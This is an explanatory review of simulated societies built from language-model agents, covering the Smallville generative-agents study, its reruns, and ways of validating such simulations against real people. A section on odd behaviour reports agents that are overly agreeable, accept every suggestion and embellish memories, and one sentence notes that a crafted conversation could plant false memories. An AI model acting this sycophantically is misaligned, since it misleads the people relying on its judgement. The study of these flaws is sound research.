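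Human steering is another uncertainty, because the agents connect through OpenClaw, a program people run on their own computers, and an owner can tell an agent what to post. The archive has the public posts but not the owners' instructions or the names of the underlying models, and Yee and Koh do not test for steering. If owners used their agents to publish code they had written or checked themselves, the single-agent threads would look better than the agents' own work. If several owners steered a discussion, a successful group thread might show people coordinating through their agents.

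## Generative Agents: a simulated town of 25

In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues chose what every character in a simulated town knew at the start, then let the town run for two simulated days without intervening, whereas owners on Moltbook may have steered their agents. One character planned a Valentine's Day party, 12 others heard about it, and five of them came. In a separate test, raters found the agents' answers to interview questions more believable than the answers people wrote when playing the same characters.

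The evidence for both results is thin. The party happened in a single run, and crowdworkers, not trained writers or actors, wrote the competing answers. Later researchers reran the town and got similar parties. But another researcher, without rerunning the town, got a similar party from two simple formulas that didn't use the agents' memory system, so the party is weak evidence that the system works.

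The town, Smallville, looks like the video game *The Sims* and has a café, a bar, a park, a college dorm, houses and shops. Its 25 characters run on GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each step, an agent produces a sentence such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal", and the program turns it into movement on the map and emojis above the character's head. The program stores the town as a tree, in which a house contains a kitchen and the kitchen contains a stove. Each agent has its own copy of the parts it has seen, which can go out of date after the agent leaves an area.

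### The memory stream

An agent's whole history would not fit in a language model's prompt, and summarizing it loses too much. Park and colleagues gave the model a summary of everything Isabella, the café owner, had experienced and asked what she was passionate about. The answer was vague and mentioned collaboration and cleanliness. When they gave the model a few well-chosen memories instead, the answer mentioned the party and making people feel welcome.

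The memory stream is a plain-English list of everything an agent has experienced. Each entry records when the program created it and when the agent last retrieved it. The first entries come from a paragraph that Park and colleagues wrote about each character. After that, the program adds observations, such as "The refrigerator is empty".

Before each decision, the program scores the memories on three properties:

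- **Recency** is 0.995 to the power of the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the memory.
- **Importance** is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gives when the program creates the memory. Cleaning a room gets a 2 and asking a crush on a date gets an 8.
- **Relevance** is the cosine similarity between the memory and the current situation, the same measure that ChatDev's consistency score uses.

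The program rescales each property so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

The final score is a weighted sum, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Suppose Isabella meets her friend Maria and the conversation turns to the party. The table scores four memories, with made-up values.

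| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella wants to host a party at the café | 10 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.73 + 0.86 + 1.00 | 2.59 |
| Maria likes to help at the café | 20 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.47 + 0.29 + 0.75 | 1.51 |
| Isabella argued with her sister | 40 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.00 + 1.00 + 0.10 | 1.10 |
| The refrigerator is empty | 0 | 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.00 | 1.00 |

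If the prompt has room for two memories, it will include the party and Maria's willingness to help, so Isabella will probably ask her to decorate. The argument was more important and the refrigerator more recent, but neither is very relevant to the conversation.

As a side effect, rescaling makes a memory's score depend on which other memories the agent has. The recency value falls only from 1 to 0.82 after 40 hours, but rescaling stretches that small difference over the whole range from 0 to 1. Similarly, one very dramatic event lowers the rescaled importance of all the agent's other memories.

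Retrieval can also return only some of the relevant memories. When an interviewer asked Tom about the party, he was not sure there was one, but he remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The program had retrieved his plan for the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it.

### Reflection and planning

An agent with only observations is poor at drawing conclusions. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a sociology student, which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, he picked Wolfgang, a dorm neighbor he met often but only in passing. Reflection is a way to get a better answer. When the importance ratings of an agent's recent memories add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program starts three steps:

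1. It gives the language model the 100 latest memories and asks for the three most important questions they can answer.
2. It retrieves memories that bear on each question.
3. It asks the model for conclusions and for the memories that support each one.

Agents save the conclusions they reach through reflection, such as Klaus's dedication to his research, in the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who also cared about research.

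Planning keeps an agent consistent through the day. When the model was asked at each moment what Klaus should do next, it had him eat lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00. So the program first has the model write a rough plan of the day in five to eight parts, then divide it into hours, and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. The plans are stored in the agent's memory, and the agent can change them in response to events.

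### Part of a day with John Lin

John Lin runs the counter at the pharmacy. His starting paragraph says that he loves his family, likes to make it easier for customers to get their medicine, and discusses local politics with his colleague Tom.

John gets up at 7 a.m., showers, has breakfast and reads the news. His son Eddy comes out of his room at 8 and mentions a music composition he has to finish that week. The program adds the conversation to John's memory stream. When John's wife Mei asks about Eddy later, the program retrieves the conversation, and John tells her about the composition. He opens the pharmacy counter by 9.

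Park and colleagues use a scene from that afternoon to explain how an agent reacts to events. At 4:56 p.m. John is home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The program searches John's memories twice, once for his relationship with Eddy and once for what Eddy is doing. The model summarizes the results: Eddy is his son, is working on a composition and likes to walk when he thinks about music. The program then asks the model whether John should react, and the model suggests that he ask about the composition. The program rewrites John's plan from that moment on and generates his opening line. It generates Eddy's side of the conversation in the same way, using Eddy's memories.

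John knows about the composition because the architecture gives the model its only record of the breakfast conversation. Any language model could produce the friendly tone and the idea of asking about someone's project.

### How raters ranked the answers

To test the architecture, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents at the end of two simulated days. The 25 questions covered self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to surprises ("Your breakfast is burning!") and reflection. Each of 100 raters watched a replay of one agent's life, then ranked five versions of the answers to one question from each category, from most to least believable.

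Three versions came from ablations that removed access to parts of the memory stream, and one from crowdworkers who wrote answers in the agent's voice. Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for matching players of similar skill in online games.

| Version | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | 29.89 | 0.72 |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 |
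| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 |
| No observations, reflection or planning | 21.21 | 0.70 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the weakest version. Park and colleagues used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which assumes independent groups, but the same raters ranked all five versions. A test for repeated rankings would suit the data better, though differences this large would almost certainly still be significant.

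Of the 8.68 points between the top and bottom versions, observations account for 4.43, reflection for 3.01 and planning for 1.24. Park and colleagues conclude that each component contributes critically, but the interviews are a poor test of planning. They removed the components in a fixed order, so no version lacked planning alone. The versions also differed only during the interview. Every agent had already lived two days with the full architecture, so the interviews could not show the mistakes that planning prevents, such as eating lunch three times. The researchers make a similar point and expect the true differences to be larger.

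Even agents with every component embellished what they remembered. Isabella knew that Sam was running for mayor but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist.

### What TrueSkill's σ measures

Park and colleagues report that the full architecture beat the weakest version by eight standard deviations, a Cohen's d of 8.16. The published figures don't give that number:

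d = (29.89 − 21.21) ÷ √((0.72² + 0.70²) ÷ 2) = 8.68 ÷ 0.71 = 12.2

Neither number is a sensible effect size, because Cohen's d should divide by how much individual results vary, while TrueSkill's σ measures the uncertainty in a rating. According to Microsoft Research, a new player starts with a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.3, and σ usually falls with each game as the system gets more data. In its example of a match between eight new players, one game lowers σ to between 4.9 and 5.7. If Park and colleagues had stopped after a few raters, σ would have been several times larger and d several times smaller, even if the raters' opinions were the same.

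TrueSkill has a separate quantity, β, for how much a player's performance varies from game to game. As described by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill*, the standard β is half the starting σ, or about 4.17. Measured against β, the difference between the two versions is 8.68 ÷ 4.17 = 2.1, which is still large. β also gives the chance that a rater puts version A above version B:

P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²))

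Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. The full architecture would rank above the weakest version about 93% of the time, above the crowdworkers 88%, and above the version without reflection 69%. If the true difference were eight standard deviations, the weakest version would almost never win.

These percentages assume the standard settings, which Park and colleagues do not state. The five ratings average 25.3, close to the standard starting value of 25, so the assumption is reasonable.

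### What the crowdworkers' score means

Each of the 25 agents had its own crowdworker, who watched the replay, read the memory stream and answered the questions in character. The first author checked only whether each worker's answer to one question was coherent and in the agent's voice, and replaced four of the 25 sets of answers.

The crowdworkers had a large advantage over the weakest version, which had no access to the agent's memories. Yet by the formula above, raters would have preferred the crowdworkers' answers only about 61% of the time, and the difference was not statistically significant. The workers may have put little effort into the task, since searching two days of an agent's notes for answers is tedious. The raters may also have favored longer or more fluent answers. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

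Park and colleagues present the crowdworkers as a basic level of competence, not the best people can do, so the result does not show that the agents are more believable than people in general. A stronger baseline would use actors or writers with time to study the character, or people answering questions about their own day.

### The Valentine's Day party

In the second test, Park and colleagues ran the whole town for two days without intervening. They measured three outcomes by interviewing all 25 agents:

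- **Spread of information.** The number of agents who knew about the party rose from 1 to 13, and the number who knew that Sam was running for mayor rose from 1 to 8.
- **New relationships.** The network density, or the share of all possible pairs in which both agents knew of each other, rose from 0.167 to 0.74.
- **Coordination.** Five of the 12 agents whom Isabella's news had reached came to the party.

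The 25 agents form 300 possible pairs, so the rise in density means that the number of pairs who knew of each other grew from about 50 to 222. The average agent knew of 4 others at the start and about 18 two days later. That seems fast for people who already live in the same small town, but agents were only asked whether they knew of someone.

Agents sometimes claim to know things they don't, so the researchers checked the memory stream for the conversation behind each "yes". They found no invented knowledge of the party or the election, and only 6 of 453 answers about other agents were invented. They don't report checking the "no" answers in a similar way. Rajiv told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely, although he had heard about Sam's candidacy. If the program similarly failed to retrieve memories during these interviews, the counts of 13 and 8 could be too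 low.

The researchers wrote some of the story in advance. They gave Isabella the intention to hold a party at her café from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14, and they gave Maria a crush on Klaus. They also wrote Sam's candidacy into his memory and many of the existing friendships into the agents' descriptions. Maria's crush mattered because she invited Klaus, and both were among the five guests. *Affordable Generative Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes further preparation in a three-agent version of the town, where Isabella's settings have her invite as many people as possible, and Klaus and Maria habitually eat lunch at her café.

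Park and colleagues call the resulting behavior emergent, since no script told anyone to pass on the news, decorate the café or turn up. This is partly fair, because Isabella could have forgotten to invite people and her guests could have forgotten to come. But the setup made the party easier to bring about. Isabella was a sociable host with a busy café and an instruction to plan a party, and the language model was trained on text about many Valentine's Day parties.

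Seven of the agents who knew about the party did not attend. In interviews, three gave reasons, such as Rajiv's upcoming art show. The other four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. People do this too, but in this case the program may not have retrieved the invitation when it wrote their plans for the day.

The paper reports one run of the full town, so it doesn't show how much the numbers vary between runs. It also has no human town for comparison, so readers can't tell whether five guests out of 12 is a realistic turnout.

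### Errors and excessive politeness

Park and colleagues describe three kinds of odd behavior. First, agents chose stranger places for their activities as they learned about more of the town. Many ate lunch at the café at first, but some switched to the bar after they discovered it, although the designers had meant it as an evening meeting place.

Second, agents broke rules that the program had never stated. Some entered shops after they closed at 5 p.m. Others walked into an occupied single-person bathroom in the dorm, assuming it had room for several people, as dorm bathrooms usually do. The researchers suggest describing the bathroom as a "one-person bathroom".

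Third, the agents were too polite and agreeable. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended their conversations by saying how good it had been to talk. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party, and she rarely refused, even though neither fitted her character. She eventually told an interviewer that she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect the cause was instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests and respond helpfully.

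The third problem, the agents' agreeableness, matters most for anyone studying groups. A better description of a bathroom can correct how agents use it, but agreeable agents will spread news, accept suggestions and settle disagreements more easily than people do. Their opinions may also shift toward those of whoever they last talked to, which a researcher could mistake for social influence.

The researchers list other limitations. The simulation was short, and they did not compare different language models. Agents may reproduce the model's stereotypes, and they may portray marginalized groups badly because the model was trained on less data about them. A carefully written conversation could plant a false memory in an agent. The run cost thousands of dollars and took several days. The characters are invented, but Park later worked on agents based on 1,000 real people.

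### Reruns of the town

Yu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, built a cheaper version of the architecture and ran the 25-agent town several times. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Infected Smallville*, ran the town with a newer model to study how the threat of disease affects social life. Three of their runs were controls without that threat.

| Run | Model | Knew about the party | Knew about the candidacy | Came to the party |
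|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Yu and colleagues, several runs | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12 to 17 | 4 to 12 | not reported |
| Choi and colleagues, control 1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 13 | not reported | 8 |
| Choi and colleagues, control 2 | GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | not reported | 6 |
| Choi and colleagues, control 3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 13 | not reported | 8 |

The spread of the invitation is fairly stable across models and versions of the software. The spread of news about the candidacy varies more, with the highest count three times the lowest. If a researcher changed the architecture and this count fell from 8 to 5 in one run, the drop would not show that the change had any effect.

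Attendance was higher with GPT-4.1 mini, although the two studies counted guests differently. Choi and colleagues counted everyone who visited the café between 5 and 7 p.m., which could include people who came only for coffee. The same five agents (Ayesha, Giorgio, Klaus, Maria and Sam) came in all three control runs, which suggests that the character descriptions largely determined who came.

Choi and colleagues also had to repair parts of the original system. The model often gave answers in the wrong format, and the program then used a fixed default, such as sending the agent to the park. The model decided whether to start a conversation by answering a yes-or-no question, and small changes in the prompt could change the answer. They replaced the question with a score from 0 to 10, which the program converts into a probability. The original interview method, which summarized a few retrieved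 memories, often left out important information, so they gave the model up to 1,000 memories directly. They do not report which behaviors in the 2023 run came from such faults, but the default may have caused some visits to the park.

### Swine flu in Smallville

Choi and colleagues copied each town on the night of February 13. The agents in one copy, but not the other, read a news article about a swine flu epidemic before bed. The table shows the averages for February 14 over three pairs of runs.

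| | Flu article | No article |
|---|---|---|
| Agents at the café during party hours | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| Minutes in public places such as the café and park, per agent | 30 | 113 |
| Conversations in the town | 74 | 143 |
| Agents who knew about the party | 10.7 | 12.7 |

Attendance fell sharply in the flu runs, as expected. Nearly as many agents knew about the party as in the control runs, so not knowing about it explains little of the drop. In interviews, agents who stayed away mentioned the flu. But Isabella postponed the party in two of the three flu runs, so the low attendance in those runs depended heavily on one agent's decision.

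The instructions may also have pushed the agents toward caution. Along with the article, each agent's prompt included a statement that a few neighbors had seemed unwell lately and a question about how the news might shape the agent's social interactions and activities. The control agents received neither. A participant in a psychology experiment could easily guess from that question what the researchers expected.

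In a seventh run, which serves as a partial check, the agents read a similar article about type 2 diabetes, which is not contagious, and seven came to the party. If the rest of the prompt was the same, the agents were responding to the risk of infection and not just to bad news. But the model would have known from its training that flu is contagious and diabetes is not, so the run shows that agents can apply that knowledge in a town but doesn't show that real people would stay home at the same rate.

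### How much of the architecture does the party need?

Yu and colleagues cut the cost by calling the model less often and giving it shorter prompts. When an agent makes a plan that closely matches an earlier one, such as a morning routine, the program reuses the stored steps instead of calling the model again. It also shortens the background for each conversation from about 2,000 tokens to about 100 by storing a summary of past events and a note on the relationship, such as "acquaintances, friendly". A two-day run of the 25-agent town used 10.9 million tokens instead of 25.4 million, and the news still spread about as far as in the original.

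Much of the original system's spending therefore went on details that made no visible difference to the party. They didn't make the agents seem more human either, at least to GPT-4. On a five-point scale from AI-like to human-like, GPT-4 gave the original agents 3.13 for their activities and 3.97 for their conversations, and gave the cheaper version 3.21 and 4.01. Activities scored lower than conversations mainly because the agents planned their days down to the minute, which GPT-4 judged machine-like.

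In repeated runs of the three-agent town, the agents eventually stopped producing new kinds of activity, because they stayed close to their descriptions and the town never changed. If variety runs out this quickly, a longer simulation might mostly repeat itself. Yu and colleagues got more variety by adding random memories to the prompts. In one case, the memory "toilet is idle" led Isabella to plan to clean the toilet before her guests arrived.

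Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, replaced the agents with two formulas. One gives the chance that an agent tells an acquaintance about the party, which is higher the closer the two are. The other gives the chance that an agent who has heard about the party will attend. Itkin fitted both to decisions by the language model DeepSeek and simulated two days on a made-up network of 25 agents.

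With about six acquaintances per agent, the invitation reached 11.4 agents on average and 4.5 attended, close to the 13 and 5 in the original simulation. The match depends on how many acquaintances each agent has. With four, the invitation reached about 7 agents, and with ten it reached about 19. When every informed agent could talk to everyone, it reached all 25.

Itkin did not have Smallville's real network, and the published figures for it differ. Park and colleagues report a starting density that implies four acquaintances per agent, which would make the formulas predict too little spread. Choi and colleagues' table of who knew whom on the morning of February 13 gives seven or eight, which would make the predictions fit well. Both numbers would soon be out of date, because the agents met many others during the run.

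The formulas leave out planning the party, decorating the café and inviting a crush, and their numbers come from a language model's judgment about when people pass on news. But without a memory stream, reflection or daily plans, they still produce about the same numbers of informed agents and guests when given a plausible network. The counts of 13 informed agents and five guests therefore can't show that the architecture works. Testing that would have required running the whole town while removing one component at a time, which Park and colleagues avoided because the runs would drift apart and become hard to compare.

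## Checking simulated societies against data on real people

Anyone who wants to learn about people from a simulated society needs to compare it with a real one, which the Smallville study did not do. Most published simulations have relied on someone's judgment that the agents seem human. The most careful comparison with real people, a study of 1,052 Americans, found that agents can predict many of a person's survey answers, but it tested each agent alone.

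### Schelling's neighborhoods

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents follow rules and a group-level pattern emerges. The economist Thomas Schelling built the best-known one around 1970 to study segregated neighborhoods. His model places two equally large groups of households at random on a big chessboard, leaving some squares empty. A household stays where it is if at least three of its eight neighbors belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to an empty square where that is true.

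With eight neighbors drawn at random, a household has an 86% chance of being content at the start, so few need to move. But each move takes a similar neighbor away from households around the old square, and some then want to move too. The board usually ends up divided into large areas with only one group, although every household would accept being in the minority.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any real city. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) points out that the model leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to minority areas. Different rules can produce the same pattern, so a simulation that reproduces it offers one possible explanation among several.

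Social scientists have argued about such models for decades. Critics objected that the rules made people too simple and that modelers often chose whatever rules seemed sensible to them. With enough adjustable settings, a model can fit almost any data. Researchers who tried to reproduce published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to be caused by software bugs. Defenders such as the political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that a simple model is a kind of thought experiment, and that adding realistic detail makes the process harder to understand.

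Language models revived the field after 2023 because agents that talk, remember and reason seem to address the complaint that simulated people are oversimplified. Larooij and Törnberg argue that these agents make it even harder to validate a model, or check it against reality. Unlike Schelling's rule, the rule a language model follows cannot be read. The same prompt can also lead to different actions, and a model may portray a group through stereotypes or repeat events from its training data.

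### What 35 studies checked

Larooij and Törnberg collected studies from five earlier surveys and a search of the Scopus database in March 2025. They kept those in which several language-model agents interact and represent human behavior. They excluded systems built to complete tasks, such as MetaGPT, and simulated surveys in which the agents never affect one another. This left 35 papers, including the Smallville study.

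One paper sorts the ways of validating a simulation by whether the check uses anything outside the simulation and whether it depends on someone's opinion.

| | Subjective | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| **External** | Crowdworkers rate whether a conversation seems human | A statistical test compares simulated and real posting habits |
| **Internal** | The researchers watch a run and interpret what they see | The researchers change a setting and measure how much the results move |

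Of the 35 papers, 22 relied mainly or entirely on subjective checks, and 15 of those had no objective evidence. The other 13 had an objective check among their main methods, usually a comparison with human data.

In 14 papers, the judges were experts (often the researchers themselves), crowdworkers or language models. Larooij and Törnberg think the weakest approach is to ask a language model how believable its own output is. They also object to the common test of asking people whether a person or a machine wrote a text, because people are bad at telling and even a poor simulation may pass. Statistical comparisons tend to be less favorable to the simulations. They show that language models write longer, more polite and more articulate messages than people do, even when readers don't notice the difference.

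The counts describe the field in early 2025, and a paper's category is a poor guide to how good its check was. Larooij and Törnberg's more serious criticism is that some of the objective comparisons measured the wrong thing.

### Operational validity

A simulation has operational validity if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose over its intended range of use. The term comes from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. A simulation can be valid for one purpose and not for another.

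Larooij and Törnberg found that in many simulations of social media, researchers wanted to test a platform's design but mainly validated the text. Suppose a company wants to know whether showing posts in chronological order would lead to fewer hostile arguments, and its researchers find that simulated posts resemble real ones in vocabulary and style. This comparison is external and objective, but it doesn't help answer the company's question, which depends on which posts people reply to, how quickly, and whether an angry reply makes them angrier. The same simulation might still be good enough to produce practice material for new moderators.

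Believability does not establish operational validity, because a rater can judge whether a person might do something but not how many people would do it. OASIS, one simulation in the review, reproduced a herd effect from Reddit, in which an early like or dislike on a comment leads others to vote the same way. The effect was stronger among the agents than among people, although each agent's vote might have looked believable on its own.

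Evaluators can also miss an agent's bad decision when the agent gives a well-written reason for it. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) call this the "fluency fallacy" in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*. For example, an agent in a simulated epidemic might explain eloquently why it stayed home, while real people with the same worries went to work.

### Interviews with 1,052 people

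If an agent represents a particular person, researchers can ask both the same questions. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, did this for 1,052 adults recruited to match the US population on traits such as age, race, region and political views.

Each participant spoke with an AI interviewer for about two hours. The questions came from the American Voices Project, a series of interviews designed by sociologists, and began with a request to tell the story of one's life. The interviewer also came up with its own follow-up questions. Participants spoke 6,491 words on average. To create each agent, the program put a participant's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

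After the interview, the participants completed four sets of tasks:

- 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and behavior;
- a 44-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits;
- five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger;
- five published experiments, in which different people saw different versions of a situation.

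The agents then completed the same tasks. Two weeks later, the participants did everything except the interview again, so Park and colleagues could measure how often people repeat their own answers.

### What a normalized accuracy of 0.85 means

On the General Social Survey, the agents gave the same answer as their participant 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first number by the second:

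normalized accuracy = 68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

Suppose Dana answers 100 questions and two weeks later gives the same answer to 80 of them. If her agent matches 68 of her first answers, it scores 68 ÷ 80 = 0.85. Luis repeats only 60 of his answers. His agent matches 54 of his first answers and scores 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90, although it is wrong more often than Dana's. Dividing by the number of repeated answers keeps an agent from losing points because its participant is inconsistent.

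A score of 0.85 does not mean that the agent gets 85% of answers right, since it still misses about 31 in 100. Nor is 1 the highest possible score. Imagine that Luis is unsure about a yes-or-no question and says yes 80% of the time, independently on each occasion. His two answers agree with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

If a person says yes 80% of the time, an agent that always says yes matches him 80% of the time and scores 0.80 ÷ 0.68 = 1.18. The best possible agent could therefore score above 1, so 0.85 may be further from the limit than it appears.

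The next table compares agents that had different information about the same people.

| What the agent knew | Survey answers | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| The interview | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The person's answers to other questions and games (100 people only) | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Age, gender, race and political ideology | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The personality scores are correlations, again divided by the participants' own consistency. An agent given only four demographic facts matched roughly 58% of survey answers, so the interview added about 11 percentage points. Many survey questions have one popular answer, so part of that 58% probably comes from giving the answer most Americans give.

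The agents still scored 0.79 with a random 80% of the interview transcript removed. They scored 0.83 with a bullet-point summary in place of the participant's own words, so most of the benefit came from the facts rather than the person's way of speaking. The gap in raw survey accuracy between the political groups that the agents predicted best and worst was 7.85 percentage points with interviews, down from 12.35 with demographic facts.

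### Later checks

Park and colleagues revised the study in 2026 under the title *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and tested two objections to the first version.

One concern was that the interview might already contain the survey's questions. The researchers compared every survey question with every interview question, 54,694 pairs in all, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar. Participants can still reveal an answer without being asked, for example by mentioning that they go to church every Sunday. An agent that uses this remark is working as intended, but it is recalling a fact about the person rather than predicting how they would respond to something new.

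The other objection was that participants might have answered carelessly the second time, which would lower their consistency and so raise the agents' normalized scores. Participants were more consistent than people in the survey's own long-term panels on 108 of 131 shared questions, as expected when the two rounds are two weeks apart instead of two years.

The revised paper is more cautious than the original. Park and colleagues write that their findings do not show that simulated answers can or should replace human ones, and that anyone who needs effect sizes or the spread of opinions must validate them separately. They also report that the agents remained too rational in the economic games even with richer information. Three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior, after the original design and analysis.

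Other tests with less information about each person gave weaker results. For *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, the polling firm Verasight gave language models people's actual voting records and one of their real answers to a related question. The models still did not consistently reproduce the survey results, and the extra information sometimes made them less accurate. Verasight has a commercial interest in surveys of real people. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of more than 480,000 survey records on which models reached only about 30% to 40% accuracy. The questions differ from those in the interview study, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the interview results probably don't carry over to agents with a short description.

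### Experiments with exaggerated effects

The five experiments tested whether a group of agents would respond to a change in the situation the way the participants did. The participants reproduced the published result in four of the five, and the agents reproduced the same four. The table gives the size of each effect as Cohen's d.

| What the experiment varied or tested | People | Agents | Agents ÷ people |
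|---|---|---|---|
| Whether harm was intentional | 9.45 | 12.59 | 1.3 |
| Fairness and emotional reactions | 0.40 | 1.48 | 3.7 |
| Benefits of intervening in a conflict | 0.90 | 2.98 | 3.3 |
| Dehumanization and willingness to harm | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.4 |
| Power and trust | 0.33 | 2.97 | 9.0 |

Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of effects. That number depends heavily on the first experiment, whose effect is at least ten times as large as any of the others. Without that experiment, the correlation is 0.75, calculated from only four points. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it can be nearly perfect even though the agents exaggerated all five effects.

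Agents that are too similar to one another would produce this exaggeration, because d is larger when answers are less spread out. Suppose a change in the situation raises the average answer of both people and agents from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.5. If the agents' answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, d is 2 for the same shift in the average. The published numbers do not show how much of the exaggeration comes from this similarity, but other studies have found the same lack of variety.

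The agents still showed significant effects in the same four experiments as people. Agents given only demographic facts also showed one in the fifth, where people showed none. The agents' results could help a researcher choose which of several experiments to run, but a researcher who used their effect sizes to decide how many participants to recruit would recruit far too few.

### From individual answers to group behavior

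In the 1,000-person study, each agent answered alone. In a simulated society, agents also react to one another, so small individual errors can matter a great deal.

A simulation can be right about almost every individual and still be wrong about the group, as a model of crowds by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows. A hundred people stand in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. One person needs nobody, the next needs one other, the next needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If a simulation gets 99 of these people right but gives the second person a threshold of two instead of one, the first agent riots and nobody joins, so the simulation predicts one rioter instead of 100.

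Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) conclude in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that a simulation does not always need accurate individuals to produce a realistic group pattern. In Schelling's model, for example, every household follows the same crude rule, and the households still end up segregated. Matching people's answers is therefore neither enough to validate a simulated society nor always necessary.

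The 1,000-person study gives some reason to doubt that agents simulate interaction accurately. The economic games were the only tasks in which participants' decisions affected other people's money. The agents' normalized correlation in these games was 0.66, the lowest of the three individual measures. Agents given interviews did not have a significantly smaller average error in the games than agents given demographic facts.

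Taillandier and colleagues call this problem the micro-to-macro validity gap. Flaws in a language model, such as a bias or a tendency to agree, affect individual agents and spread through their conversations. The resulting group pattern may look plausible but have the wrong cause. A flaw can grow as it spreads, as in Granovetter's crowd. It can also pull every agent toward the model's default opinion, which is harder to notice because the simulation looks stable.

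To detect this pull, they propose an index of how much variety a population loses:

index = 1 − (variance of opinions now ÷ variance at the start)

If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. People in a discussion also influence one another, so the index has to be compared with that of a human group.

Taillandier and colleagues also propose replacing the agents with random choosers that make each choice as often as the agents did but ignore one another. If the group outcome stays the same, the agents' conversations are not needed to explain it. Itkin's two formulas for the party in Smallville were a similar test, but they allowed the news to spread. Taillandier and colleagues do not try either of their proposed methods on a simulation.

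### Simulated populations vary less than human ones

In the beauty contest game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 favored the same numbers as people, 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers in between much less often than people did, so it matched the typical player but missed many of the unusual ones.

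Wu and colleagues call this the "average persona" and trace it to training. A language model learns to predict likely text, so it favors common opinions over rare ones. Agents given different biographies may still act alike. Taillandier and colleagues add that pushing agents harder to play distinct roles can turn them into caricatures.

A simulation could match the average threshold in Granovetter's crowd exactly and still get the outcome completely wrong if its agents lacked variety. The average person there joins after 49.5 others. If all 100 agents had that threshold, nobody would join, because nobody would go first.

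Wu and colleagues examined 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their agents with human data or published findings, and all 14 checked the average. Nine also checked the variance, and seven of these found that agents varied less than people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions where variance should matter a lot, such as how opinions polarize, but only four of these checked both the average and the variance.

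They recommend different limits depending on the kind of error. If the simulation's average matches the human data but its variance is too low, a researcher can still describe qualitative patterns, such as a market forming a bubble. The researcher should be wary of exact proportions and should not treat one agent's path as representing a person's. If the average is wrong too, researchers may learn little about people from the simulation. Most of the 21 studies made only qualitative claims about groups, so missing checks were a more common problem than exaggerated conclusions.

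### Prediction and mechanism

Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, distinguish predicting an outcome from explaining it. A barometer, for example, helps predict the weather but does not cause it. They also quote the philosopher Carl Craver's observation that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, although most people don't multiply that way.

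A model that reproduces a pattern has what modelers call generative sufficiency. To explain the pattern, the researcher must also say which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process, and give reasons to believe they do. The correspondence is easy to state in Schelling's model, where a household's rule stands for a family's preference about its neighbors, and anyone can ask families whether they have that preference. In a simulation with language models, the agents may spread a rumor because the model represents something like human curiosity, or because its training data contains many stories in which rumors spread.

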